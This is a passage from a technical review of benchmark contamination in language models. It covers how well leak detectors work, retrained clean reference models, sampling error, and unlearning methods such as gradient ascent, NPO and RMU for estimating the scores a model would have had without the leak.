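| Before filtering | 150 | 350 | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Flagged and removed | 120 | 35 | 155 | | |
| After filtering | 30 | 315 | 345 | about 170 | about 49.3% |

If the model would have answered 45% of all the items correctly without the leak, filtering has removed about 10.7 of the 15 points of inflation and left 4.3. In an appendix, Chai and colleagues give the general formula. Let *α* be the share of items that leaked, *m* the share of leaked items the detector misses, and *f* the share of clean items it wrongly flags. With accuracies *a* on leaked items and *c* on clean ones,

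*filtered score = [(1−α)(1−f)c + αma] / [(1−α)(1−f) + αm]*

The remaining inflation is the leaked share of the surviving items multiplied by *a − c*, which in the example is 30/345 × 50, or 4.3 points. It reaches zero only if the detector misses no leaked items, and for a given detector it grows with the amount of leakage. With 15 leaked items instead of 150, the same detector would leave about 0.3 points. Chai and colleagues confirmed this pattern on an MMLU model they had contaminated. Their Min-K% detector missed about 14% of leaked items and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones, and substantial inflation remained when many items had leaked.

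A detection rate of 80% is also optimistic for items that appeared only a few times in the training data. By the calculation for Hubble, Min-K%++ would catch about 16% of items that appeared once. Filtering would then leave 126 leaked items in the example and lower the score only from 60% to 59.3%. An evaluator who saw such a small change might conclude that contamination had hardly affected the score.

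The true value of 45% assumes that leakage is unrelated to difficulty. If the model would have answered 60% of the leaked items correctly without the leak, the counterfactual score would be 49.5%, and the filtered score would be almost right by accident. If it would have answered only 30% of them correctly, the filtered score would still be off by almost 9 points.

Chai and colleagues' formula also requires the items that remain after filtering to be typical of their group. Detectors based on probability may leave items that are not. They tend to miss items the model memorized weakly, on which its accuracy may be below 95%, and to flag clean items with predictable wording, which may be easier than average. Both tendencies would make the filtered score lower than the formula predicts.

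Filtering works better as a check on a comparison when few items have leaked. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* compared a method of selecting training data with random selection. Dropping the 163 evaluation items that shared a run of 13 words with one corpus raised the method's advantage from 2.05 to 2.10 points. Overlap with those items could not explain the advantage, although the search would have missed reworded copies.

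### Whether later training hides the traces

Developers usually train a model further after a leak and before release. This later training can remove traces of the leak while leaving much of the score inflation, so a negative detection result does not rule out an inflated score.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary data and half the questions from six benchmarks, with solutions from a stronger model. They then trained it on clean problems with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards the model for generating correct answers. The average AUC of the loss detector fell from 0.75 to 0.61, and after longer training it was close to chance. The contaminated model still scored 7.1 points above a clean fine-tuned model and 5.0 points above a clean model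 that had also received reinforcement learning, so the extra training explains only some of the 7.1-point gap.

The researchers attribute the effect to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much one update can change the probability of an answer. Their analysis suggests that it mainly restrains unusual correct answers, which are more common on unseen questions. Ordinary correct answers then guide the update, and the model becomes more confident on unseen questions, which narrows the gap that detectors rely on. The loss detector's AUC fell by 0.14 with clipping and by only 0.02 without it. Further fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the leak.

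Detection was also poor when the leak happened in the final stage of training. The same researchers took models that had already learned to reason and fine-tuned them on benchmark questions with step-by-step solutions. One 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but most detectors performed near chance. The model had become more confident on similar unseen questions as well as on the leaked ones. An outside evaluator also has only the questions and answers, not the reasoning text on which the model trained.

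Benchmark questions can also leak into reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this stage rewards correct results and does not train the model to reproduce a given text, so it leaves little trace in the text's probability. On two 7-billion-parameter models, detectors based on probability had average AUCs between 0.42 and 0.59. The paper's alternative, Self-Critique, has the model solve a problem twice, the second time in a different way, and compares its uncertainty at each token of the two answers. If the patterns are very similar, the model has probably settled on one rewarded line of reasoning. Self-Critique raised the average AUC to 0.70 and 0.64, still too low for a reliable item-by-item forget set. It is less clear how much practical harm such leaks do, since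 adding benchmark questions to a short run of reinforcement learning in the Qwen experiment did not significantly raise scores.

Traces of pretraining seem to last longer. Lau and colleagues found that their detector's AUC on two Pythia models stayed at 0.968 after fine-tuning and after preference training, which teaches a model to favor the answers people prefer. On OLMo 7B it fell from 0.910 to 0.859. These results are compatible with the Qwen experiment, because they concern whole datasets from pretraining and the later training did not include GRPO-style reinforcement learning.

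### From detector to forget set

When the training data are available, an evaluator can search them for n-gram matches and reworded copies of benchmark items, then build the forget set from the documents found. A match shows that the model was exposed to an item, but not that the exposure raised its score. Wei and colleagues found no memorization at the end of training in smaller Hubble models when the inserted texts appeared only in the first quarter. Including documents that the model has not retained in the forget set is harmless in principle, because a model retrained without them would score about the same.

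When the training data are not available, a whole-benchmark test can help the evaluator decide whether a correction is worth attempting. If it is, it may make sense to put every item in the forget set, whether or not a detector flagged it. Under the retraining standard, including an item that was never in *D* changes nothing, while omitting a leaked item leaves in place any score inflation it caused. An actual unlearning method may lower accuracy on the unseen items, however, so the evaluator has to check for this. Even with every item included, the forget set would still lack any solutions and discussions that count as contamination under the chosen definition.

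A negative result is much less informative. In the example of 500 items, each item starts with a 30% chance of having leaked. If the detector catches 80% of leaked items, an unflagged item still has a 9% chance. If it catches only 16%, the rate calculated for single copies in Hubble, the chance is 29%, almost the same as before the test. A negative result for a whole benchmark is also hard to interpret, because the leak may have involved only a few copies or translations, or the model may have gone through reinforcement learning afterward. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore recommends that an audit record what the detector was meant to detect, what access it had, the data used to calibrate it and its false alarm rate. Even with that information, a negative result does not justify treating the raw score as the counterfactual score.

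## Retraining without the benchmark as a reference

The most direct way to find the counterfactual score is to train a model on *D∖B*. This requires no theory of how a model stores leaked answers or how recall and ability combine to produce its score, so researchers check unlearning and other methods against retrained models.

In practice, researchers usually add known benchmark items to a corpus that seems mostly free of them, rather than removing the benchmark from a corpus that contains it. They then measure the difference the items make, knowing exactly which items leaked and how many times. Four designs are common.

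| Design | Contaminated score | Reference score | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired runs | A model trained with the items | A second model trained the same way without them | Two full runs |
| Held-out items | Items inserted into the training data | Similar items kept out of the same run | One full run |
| Late insertion | A partly trained model that sees the items and then continues training | The same model continuing without them | Part of a run |
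| Fine-tuned stand-in | A finished model fine-tuned on the items | The same model fine-tuned without them | One or two short runs |

### Paired runs

Wei and colleagues' Hubble project has eight core models. Each has 1 or 8 billion parameters and was trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and each combination comes in a clean and a contaminated version. The inserted texts include items from MMLU, HellaSwag, PiQA and several other benchmarks, with their correct answers, as well as book passages and invented biographies. For most datasets, the researchers randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They placed each copy between two ordinary documents and otherwise kept the content and order of the training data closely matched between the clean and contaminated versions. The inserted text made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

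The copy counts are accurate only if the corpus held no copies to begin with. The researchers therefore removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the longer inserted texts. Short test items can match many documents by chance, so the researchers kept those documents and instead dropped any test item that already appeared word for word in the corpus.

An evaluator with a clean twin can compare the two models on leaked items, which gives the inflation, and on items that neither model saw. In Hubble, the second comparison exposed a problem with ELLie, a test of whether models understand sentences with words left out. The clean models scored close to zero, but the contaminated ones scored above 50% even on items with no copies in the training data. Many ELLie items share their first sentence, and random assignment had put these near-duplicates into different groups. Without the clean models,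 an evaluator could have mistaken the contaminated models' score on the unseen items for the counterfactual score.

Training a 1-billion-parameter Hubble model on 100 billion tokens took 1,130 GPU-hours. An 8-billion-parameter model took 7,620 GPU-hours, or about five days on 64 GPUs. The whole project used about 200,000 GPU-hours.

For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem test set from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for which the model has to write out a solution. They trained a separate model for each combination of number of copies and model size, which ranged from 34 million to 344 million parameters. With up to 10 copies, scores stayed near those of the models trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the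 maximum.

The researchers then tested whether the contaminated models had learned any mathematics. They reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and separately changed the numbers but kept the wording. Models trained on as many as 316 copies scored no higher than 0.04% on either version, so the gains had vanished. But the clean models also scored about 0%, so the test could not detect an improvement too small to produce a correct solution. Larger models can behave very differently. LLaMA-3-8B kept almost all its gain when Chai and colleagues paraphrased the leaked questions.

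At high copy counts, the paired models may differ in how much ordinary text they saw, as well as in the leak. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. If that total includes the inserted copies, 316 of them would fill about 6% of the largest model's training data and 65% of the smallest model's, so the contaminated small model would have seen much less ordinary text than its clean counterpart.

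The measured inflation also depends on test settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, scores fell by a factor of about 2 at low contamination and up to 40 at high contamination. One unlikely token can lead a model away from a memorized solution, and this is more likely in longer solutions. Both models in a pair therefore need the same settings, as well as reliable scoring. The researchers found that a widely used scoring program accepted only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions, and they helped correct it.

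### Held-out items in one run

Another design uses less compute by getting both scores from one model. Bordt and colleagues pooled questions from seven benchmarks, kept 10,000 out of the training data, and inserted other groups of questions, repeating each group a different number of times. The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla study found makes the best use of a fixed compute budget.

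| Parameters | Held-out items | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

For the 774-million-parameter model, four copies raised accuracy from 49.2% to 64.8%, a gain of 15.6 points. This gain equals the inflation on the leaked items only if the two groups were equally hard and the leak did not help with the held-out questions. Random assignment makes the groups similar in difficulty on average, and the near-duplicate filtering described earlier addresses the second condition.

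Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, carried out ten unrelated experiments in a single training run. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, and the experiments changed 1.8% of those tokens. One experiment repeated the contamination study. Four copies raised accuracy by about 1 point and 144 copies by 19 points, far less than in the table. The main reason is probably that this model trained on about seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, which gave it more time to forget.

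Bordt and Pawelczyk could also compare this model with OLMo-2-1B, an open model that had the same initial weights and saw the same batches of text in the same order, apart from the experimental changes. On 10,000 held-out benchmark questions, OLMo-2-1B scored 55.51% and the experimental model 55.15%, so the ten experiments barely lowered the score. The experimental run took 15 days on eight H100 processors. They needed much less compute for OLMo-2-1B, because its developers had already trained it and they had to rerun only the last 10,000 steps.

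Held-out questions can still mislead if they resemble the leaked ones. In a separate test, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained the model on the answers to ARC-Easy, and its accuracy on the related ARC-Challenge rose by 6.2 points. ARC-Challenge would therefore be a poor source of held-out questions if ARC-Easy had leaked. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the single-run design messier than separate runs, but acknowledge that the cost of separate runs limited the size of their models.

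### Late insertion and fine-tuned stand-ins

Researchers can avoid most of the computation by starting from a partly trained model. Bordt and colleagues took intermediate versions of two open models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, inserted four copies of every question from four benchmarks into the training data, and continued training. They used the original OLMo runs as the clean baseline, so they did not have to hold out any questions. For the larger model, even this partial run took six weeks on four H100 processors.

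*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* describes a similar design for researchers who can't repeat pretraining. The design starts with four public base models and continues training two versions of each on 25 billion tokens. The data for one version includes five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets within the first 2 billion tokens. Most of the training data therefore comes after the test sets, as it might if a benchmark leaked partway through a real run.

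Fine-tuning a finished model with and without the benchmark takes the least compute of these designs. Chai and colleagues made their clean and contaminated twins this way, as did the researchers who contaminated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The twins share all their earlier training, which removes much of the random variation between models. But if the original model had already memorized part of the benchmark, both twins would start with that advantage, and the difference between their scores would reflect only the added copies. A leak introduced by fine-tuning is also recent and concentrated, so it may raise scores more than the same number of copies scattered through pretraining.

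### Natural forgetting

A model can lose the benefit of a leak by continuing to train on other text. In the OLMo-7B experiment, the inserted questions raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had fallen by 87%, to about 2 points. Scores on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy no longer differed significantly from the clean baseline, but HellaSwag and PiQA scores were still inflated by about 2 points. OLMo-1B gained 15 points and lost 96% of the gain after only 1% of its remaining training. When Bordt and colleagues adjusted for model size, the two forgetting curves lined up, which suggests that a model with six times as many parameters needs about six times as much new text to forget.

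By this measure, a model can completely forget leaked questions. The researchers inserted questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model and then continued training for another five times the Chinchilla amount. By the end, even questions that had appeared 144 times gave no advantage. But the later text has to be new as well as plentiful. When the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens after the leak, forgetting leveled off before the advantage disappeared.

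Weight decay, a common training setting, explains part of this. At each step, the training algorithm shrinks every weight slightly before adding the latest update. Let *γᵢ* be the learning rate at step *i* and *λ* the strength of the decay. The share of an update from step *s* that remains directly in the weights at step *t* is

*w(s, t) = (1 − γₛ₊₁λ) × (1 − γₛ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − γₜλ)*

If *γλ* is constant at 0.00003, about 5% of the update remains after 100,000 steps. In experiments, Bordt and colleagues found that models forget faster than this formula predicts, and that they forget even without weight decay. They therefore use the formula as a rough upper limit on how much a model retains. Their heuristic estimate is that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. However, early text also affects later updates,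 so it can still influence the model after its own update has decayed.

The timing of copies also affects how much a model memorizes. In Hubble, models memorized more of the texts when they were inserted only in the last quarter of training than when they were spread over the whole run. But when Bordt and colleagues scattered copies of questions at random through training, the questions with the most evenly spaced copies gave the largest advantage, ahead of those whose copies happened to cluster near the end. A solution that people repost on the web for years may therefore be harder for a model to forget than a single batch of copies.

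The later study by Bordt and Pawelczyk also found substantial forgetting, though it was not complete. Questions that had appeared 144 times early in training still gave a statistically significant advantage after training on a further five times the Chinchilla amount of data. So did questions that had appeared four times, but questions with counts in between did not. The researchers suspect that the result for four copies reflects differences between the groups of questions, which can occur even with random assignment.

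Because of natural forgetting, a model's score can be accurate even if the model saw the benchmark during training. If a few copies leaked early in a long training run, the counterfactual score may be almost the same as the raw score. An unlearning method that lowered the score by 10 points in that case would mostly be removing ability.

### Whether a faded gain returns

A gain that has faded from a base model may reappear when the developer trains the model further. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* tested this on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Scores rose sharply just after the leak, but by the end of the 25 billion tokens of training, the contaminated models had little or no consistent lead over their clean counterparts. The researchers then post-trained both versions on the benchmarks' official training splits, which did not contain the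 leaked test items. They used either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, or GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier.

After either kind of post-training, the contaminated models led by more than 2 points, and by as much as 4, in every reported case except the smallest Qwen model fine-tuned on GSM8K. The researchers conclude that continued pretraining had hidden the leaked information without erasing it.

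The evidence for this is suggestive. The paper's error formula gives 95% ranges of up to almost ±4 points on GSM8K (1,319 test items) and about ±6 on MBPP (500 items). Most of the individual gaps are therefore within sampling error, and the main evidence is that the same pattern appears across models and tasks. Bordt and Pawelczyk replicated the forgetting but did not test whether later training restored the gain.

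After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had a larger lead on the leaked benchmarks but almost none on similar tests that had not leaked, GSMPlus for mathematics and HumanEval for code. After GRPO, they also led on these unleaked tests, though by less than on the leaked benchmarks. The models may have learned something useful from the leaked items or benefited from seeing the exact prompt format that the researchers used in testing. Both effects count as inflation, so an evaluator who wants to remove recall but keep skill would need to compare the models on the unleaked tests as well.

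Schaeffer and colleagues found that the effect of fine-tuning depends on how heavily the model was contaminated. They fine-tuned their models on MATH's training split and measured loss on the test set. Loss fell for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set, stayed the same at 10, and rose for models that had seen more. Tests on problems with changed numbers suggested that the heavily contaminated models were getting better at new problems while forgetting the memorized solutions, and that the forgetting had the larger effect on test loss.

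These results don't contradict the Qwen and Gemma experiment, which used only five copies and addressed a different question. Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model before and after fine-tuning, but a clean model's loss also falls when it is trained on similar problems. Only comparing the two models after fine-tuning can show whether the contaminated model's lead has returned.

A retrained reference has to go through the same post-training as the model under test. An evaluator who compared only the base models could find no inflation, even if the post-trained model that people use had a score inflated by several points.

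### Sampling error

Even a perfectly matched reference gives an uncertain score, because a benchmark is a limited sample of the questions that someone could ask. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* items correctly, the standard error of its score is

*SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)*

For a score of 43% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.43 × 0.57/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 points either side, from roughly 39% to 47%.

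Inflation is the difference between two scores, each with its own error. Suppose the contaminated model scores 53% on 500 items and the reference scores 43% on a different 500. The standard error of the 10-point difference is about 3.1 points, so the 95% range is about 4 to 16 points. An evaluator could say that the leak raised the score, but not precisely by how much.

Giving both models the same items reduces the error, because differences in difficulty affect both scores and largely cancel out. Only the items on which the models disagree contribute to the difference. Let *b* be the share that only the contaminated model answers correctly, and *c* the share that only the reference does. Then

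*inflation = b − c*

*SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)*

Suppose only the contaminated model is right on 70 of the 500 items, and only the reference model is right on 20. The inflation is still 10 points, but the standard error falls to about 1.8 points, and the 95% range runs from about 6 to 14. Two separate samples would each need almost three times as many items to give the same precision. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* calculates its ranges as if the two scores were independent, but both models answered the same questions, so a paired calculation would probably narrow the ranges.

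This calculation works with paired runs but not with a single run with held-out items, because the single run's leaked and held-out questions are different. The single-run design therefore needs larger samples. With 10,000 held-out questions, Bordt and colleagues had a standard error of about half a point for the reference score. They still chose not to study single copies, because the effect in early trials was often only 1 or 2 points, which was within their margin of error.

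### Differences between training runs

A larger benchmark doesn't reduce the randomness of training, which comes from the initial weights and the order of the text. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of *s*, the average of *k* references has a standard error of *s/√k* from this source. If *s* is 1 point, one reference would typically be off by about a point, and halving that error would take four references.

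Few researchers can afford repeated runs. Schaeffer and colleagues trained one model for each combination of size and copy count, and the error ranges in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* leave out variation between runs. A cheaper safeguard is to match the random choices, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did by giving the twins the same initial weights and batches. In the first ten steps of training, shuffling the data seemed to change the model's loss more than all ten experiments did. Matching removes much of this noise, but it still measures the leak's effect in only one pair of runs, and another pair might give a somewhat different result.

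### Cost and scale

The largest obstacle is the compute needed to retrain a model near the frontier. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By this estimate, Llama 3 405B, which was released in 2024 and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took roughly 1,500 times as much compute as the largest Hubble model. Retraining it once as a reference would take around 55 million GPU-hours at the speed of the Hubble runs. A developer who wanted references for several benchmarks, or several references for one, would have to retrain it more than once. An outside evaluator would also need the original training data and methods.

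An evaluator can retrain a small model instead of a large one, but the score inflation measured in the small model can't be applied directly to the large one. Larger models memorize more from the same exposure. When Bordt and colleagues trained models on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of each benchmark question raised accuracy by 5 points with 124 million parameters and by 20 points with 1.6 billion. More training data reduces the inflation. With 12 copies, the 124-million-parameter model gained 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount of data and had no detectable gain at 15 times that amount. An estimate for the large model would have to account for both effects, and for differences in post-training and in when the exposure occurred.

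Small models are also poor at many of the tasks that matter. The clean 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens scored 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Almost every question that a leak helps such a model answer is one it would otherwise have guessed. A correction method can therefore look accurate on a weak model, which has little ability to lose, and still remove too much ability from a strong one.

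### Corpora that are not quite clean

The reference model can also be contaminated by copies of the benchmark in its training data. Bordt and colleagues did not remove existing copies of their benchmarks from the web corpus. Most of the roughly 44,000 questions had no significant overlap with the corpus, but some from MMLU, ARC-Easy and BoolQ did. The researchers point out that their comparison still measures the effect of the additional copies. However, it does not give the score of a model that had seen no copies.

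Hubble's decontamination was more thorough, but it looked for matching wording, so reworded or translated items could have stayed in both the clean and the contaminated corpus. These items would help both models in a pair equally, and comparing their scores would miss that part of the inflation. If the evaluator counts paraphrases as contamination, the reference score would be too high.

To test paraphrases, Wei and colleagues trained two models on reworded MMLU items. Both scored at chance on the originals, but Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens are close to chance on MMLU anyway, so this is weak evidence that paraphrases are harmless. After training on reworded versions of the invented biographies, however, the 8-billion-parameter model could pick out a person's missing detail 89% of the time when given the rest of the text, compared with 100% after training on exact copies. Since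 models can learn facts from paraphrases, building a reference for a factual benchmark requires searching for reworded text as well as exact matches.

### Leaks from fine-tuning and from pretraining

Fine-tuned stand-ins take much less compute to produce, but unlearning methods developed on them may not work on pretraining leaks. Wei and colleagues note that two existing unlearning benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, use material that models learned in fine-tuning, and they offer Hubble as a test on pretraining data.

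A leak during fine-tuning is probably easier to remove, because it comes in a short period at the end of training and the model has had little chance to learn other things that build on it. The researcher also usually has the model from just before the leak, and knows that a fairly small change to the weights would restore that earlier model. In the OLMo experiments, most of the gain from a recent burst of copies disappeared after a modest amount of further training, which is consistent with this.

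A pretraining leak may be spread over hundreds of thousands of steps, mixed with solutions and discussions of the same questions. Later training has changed the same weights many times, and no earlier version of the model has all of its ability and none of the leak. The effect of evenly spaced copies also seems to last longer. If the Qwen and Gemma results hold up, some of the leaked information can survive without showing in raw scores, so a method might appear to have removed information that further training would bring back.

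This argument rests on how the two kinds of leak arise. Testing it would require giving the same model the same items at both stages, matching the initial score inflation, and applying the same unlearning method to each. A fine-tuned leak could be harder to unlearn if the model saw the items many times, since repetition strengthens memorization at any stage. Until someone runs that comparison, success on a fine-tuned stand-in is weak evidence that a method would recover the counterfactual score of a model that saw the benchmark during pretraining.

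## Unlearning the benchmark from the model's weights

If retraining a model without the benchmark is too expensive, an evaluator can instead train the contaminated model further to remove the benchmark's influence. As in ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to lower a number called the loss, and the choice of loss determines how the resulting model behaves. Most unlearning losses are lowest when the model fails on the forget set (here, the benchmark items), but a baseline should match the success rate of a model that never saw those items.

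Suppose that a model trained without the question about the falling stone would give the right answer, 45 meters, a probability of 0.60, and that the contaminated model gives it 0.90. Unlearning should lower the probability to 0.60, but the evaluator doesn't know that number.

### Lowering the probability of the answer

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs ordinary training in reverse. It lowers the probability *p(y | x)* that the model gives to the answer *y* on item *x*, by minimizing

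*gradient-ascent loss = average of log p(y | x) over the forget set*

Reversing the updates is meant to recover a model that never received them, but the loss has no lowest point, because log *p* falls without limit as *p* approaches zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the steps stay about the same size even after the model has stopped giving the answer, so the weights keep changing. In its tests on TOFU, a set of biographies of invented authors, the model's general performance quickly fell to zero and its output turned to gibberish. Its resemblance to a retrained model improved briefly and then collapsed.

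Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), comes from a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO drops the preferred answers and treats every answer in the forget set as rejected. Let *r* be the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and let *β* be a positive constant. Then

*NPO loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + rᵝ) over the forget set*

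Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent update for each item, multiplied by

*weight = 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ)*

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks toward zero as the model forgets the item. With *β* = 1, an answer whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its starting value gets a weight of 0.18. This greatly slows the collapse. On TOFU, methods based on NPO were the first to give reasonable results when the model had to forget at least half the authors.

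However, NPO does not stop at the right probability, because its loss is lowest when the answer's probability is zero. When the probability of "45 meters" reaches 0.60, *r* is 0.67 and the weight is 0.80, so NPO still pushes the probability down at four-fifths of its initial strength. It also gives the same initial push to an item that the model would have answered just as confidently without the leak, although nothing about that item should change.

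### Disrupting the model's representation of the question

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the model's activations, the numbers that represent a text inside the model as it passes from layer to layer. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives its loss in two parts. Write *h(x)* for the activations at a chosen layer and *h₀(x)* for their values before unlearning. For a text *x* from the forget set and *z* from the retain set,

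*RMU loss = ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + w‖h(z) − h₀(z)‖²*

Here *u* is a random direction, *c* sets how far along *u* the activations should go, and *w* weights the second part. The first part replaces the model's representation of the forget set with something meaningless, and the second keeps the representation of everything else from changing. In the basic method, *c* is a fixed number. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant that sets *c* for each text in proportion to the size of the original activations.

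RMU was designed to remove hazardous knowledge. An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the method under another name, steered the activations toward those of a model told it was a novice in the subject. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on questions about biological threats fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points. Near-chance accuracy is a success when the aim is to remove a whole field of knowledge. That aim is also why the forget set contained research papers instead of the test questions.

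RMU's loss has a lowest point, unlike gradient ascent's, but the random direction is unrelated to how a clean model would represent the stone question. If RMU worked perfectly on that question, the model would pick 45 meters about a quarter of the time. The retain term doesn't correct this, because it protects performance on other texts and doesn't specify how well the model should do on the forget set.

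### Where to stop

All three methods may pass through the right score as they lower accuracy, so an evaluator could try to stop them there. The final score then depends on settings unrelated to the leak. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports RMU runs on arithmetic with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Accuracy on the arithmetic to be forgotten fell from 86.75% to 22.75% with the smallest learning rate, to 3.5% with a rate 1.5 times as large, and to zero with a rate about three times as large. In the same runs, accuracy on the arithmetic to be kept fell from 87.5% to 75.75%, 52% and 14%.

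The number of passes through the forget set matters as much. In *SALAD*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested six unlearning methods on benchmark leaks in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on ordinary Verilog code together with one of two benchmarks, RTLLM or VerilogEval, and then made it unlearn that benchmark. They tested each model on the other benchmark, so the scores measure the effect on a related ability and don't provide a clean baseline for the leaked items. The table shows single-attempt scores on VerilogEval for models that had learned and then unlearned RTLLM. The clean model scored 38, and the contaminated model scored 43 before unlearning.

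| Method | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 48 | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 43 | 29 | 14 |
| Training on alternative answers | 45 | 37 | 23 |
| NPO | 46 | 41 | 33 |
| SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't refer to the starting model | 35 | 37 | 32 |
| RMU | 31 | 39 | 35 |

Wang and colleagues recommend RMU and SimNPO, which stayed closest to the clean model overall. NPO's score crossed the clean model's between the second and third passes, but finding that point requires already having the clean model. For the leaked benchmark, they measured how much of the reference text the model still reproduced and how strongly a detector reacted. Neither measure gives the accuracy of a model that had never seen the items.

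Even if we knew the correct total, we would not know when to stop unlearning. Each item has its own counterfactual loss, which is the loss a retrained model would have on it, and some items reach theirs sooner than others. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call this the "missing targets" problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*. In their tests on image classifiers, SCRUB, a popular unlearning method, pushed some images past their counterfactual loss before others had reached theirs. For some items the loss should hardly rise, because a retrained model would learn the answer from similar examples. A stopping time that gave the right average could still be wrong for most items.

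The result of unlearning can also depend on the order in which the model learned its training data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study methods that use only the forget set, such as basic gradient ascent and NPO. They prove that if two copies of a simple linear model learn the same datasets in different orders and then undergo the same gradient ascent, their predictions eventually diverge exponentially. Both copies have the same retrained model as their reference, so they can't both match it for long.

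Their experiments with language models are consistent with this. They fine-tuned copies of each model on four datasets, changing only the position of the safety data, and then made every copy unlearn the safety data. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the learned refusals by 14.9 if the safety data had come first, but by only 2.9 if it had come last. The damage to GSM8K accuracy varied by more than 20 points depending on the order. The models forgot recent data slowly, which also weakens the expectation that leaks late in training are easier to remove, at least with these methods. The results don't cover methods that use the retain set.

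### Training toward a target

Another approach is to choose a target output for each item and train the model toward it. This training has a stopping point, and whether it is the right one depends on the target.

Georgiev and colleagues first tried the ideal target, the actual outputs of retrained models. They fine-tuned the original image classifier to minimize the squared difference between its outputs and those of the retrained one, using the forget set and a small sample of the retain set. The result closely matched the retrained models and took less than 5% of the computation needed for full retraining. Retraining from scratch took more than 60% of the full computation to do as well on the forget set. Once the outputs for an item matched the retrained model's, they generally stayed that way, so stopping late did little harm. But an evaluator who had the retrained model's outputs could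 calculate its score directly, without unlearning.

They then replaced the real outputs with predictions. A datamodel predicts a model's output on an item from the list of examples in its training set. To build one, the researchers train many models on random parts of the data and estimate the effect *bᵢ(x)* of each training example *i* on the output for *x*. The target is then

*target output for x = current output for x − sum of bᵢ(x) over the forget set*

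Training toward these predicted targets worked nearly as well as training toward the real ones. When the forget set consisted of related images, predictions that included only each example's effect on itself were much worse. Benchmark items are also related to one another, so this simplification would probably fail for them too. The amount of computation is a larger obstacle, because the estimates for a small image classifier came from between 1,000 and 40,000 retrained models. Faster approximations exist but gave worse results, and none of these experiments involved a language model.

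An evaluator could also compute a benchmark score directly from the predicted outputs, without changing the weights. Georgiev and colleagues change the weights because a company may have to delete the original model for privacy reasons, or may want to deploy or share the new one. An evaluator has less reason to change them, though doing so produces a model that can be run on other tests.

Unlearning targets that take less compute usually train the model to answer as if it knew nothing. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025), the model trains on multiple-choice questions about a person until it gives every option the same probability. It then refused 92.72% of open questions about the people it was meant to forget. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) penalizes any output that stands out from the rest. With four options, both methods aim for a success rate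 of 25%. This suits private facts, which a model can't work out, but a model that knows some physics should do much better than 25% on the stone question.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) comes closer to imitating a model that never saw the data. It uses the model's uncertainty about invented facts, which the model can't have learned, as a guide. This could be reasonable for a benchmark of obscure facts, but it would set the target too low for most benchmarks, because a model that never saw them could still answer some of the items.

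### Estimating the target from five contaminated models

Sun and colleagues designed Uncertainty-Based Decontamination (UBD) to estimate the probability a clean model would give each option on a benchmark item. The method doesn't require a clean model or knowledge of which items leaked. It does require several versions of the contaminated model, trained on the same data with different random seeds, which change some of the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

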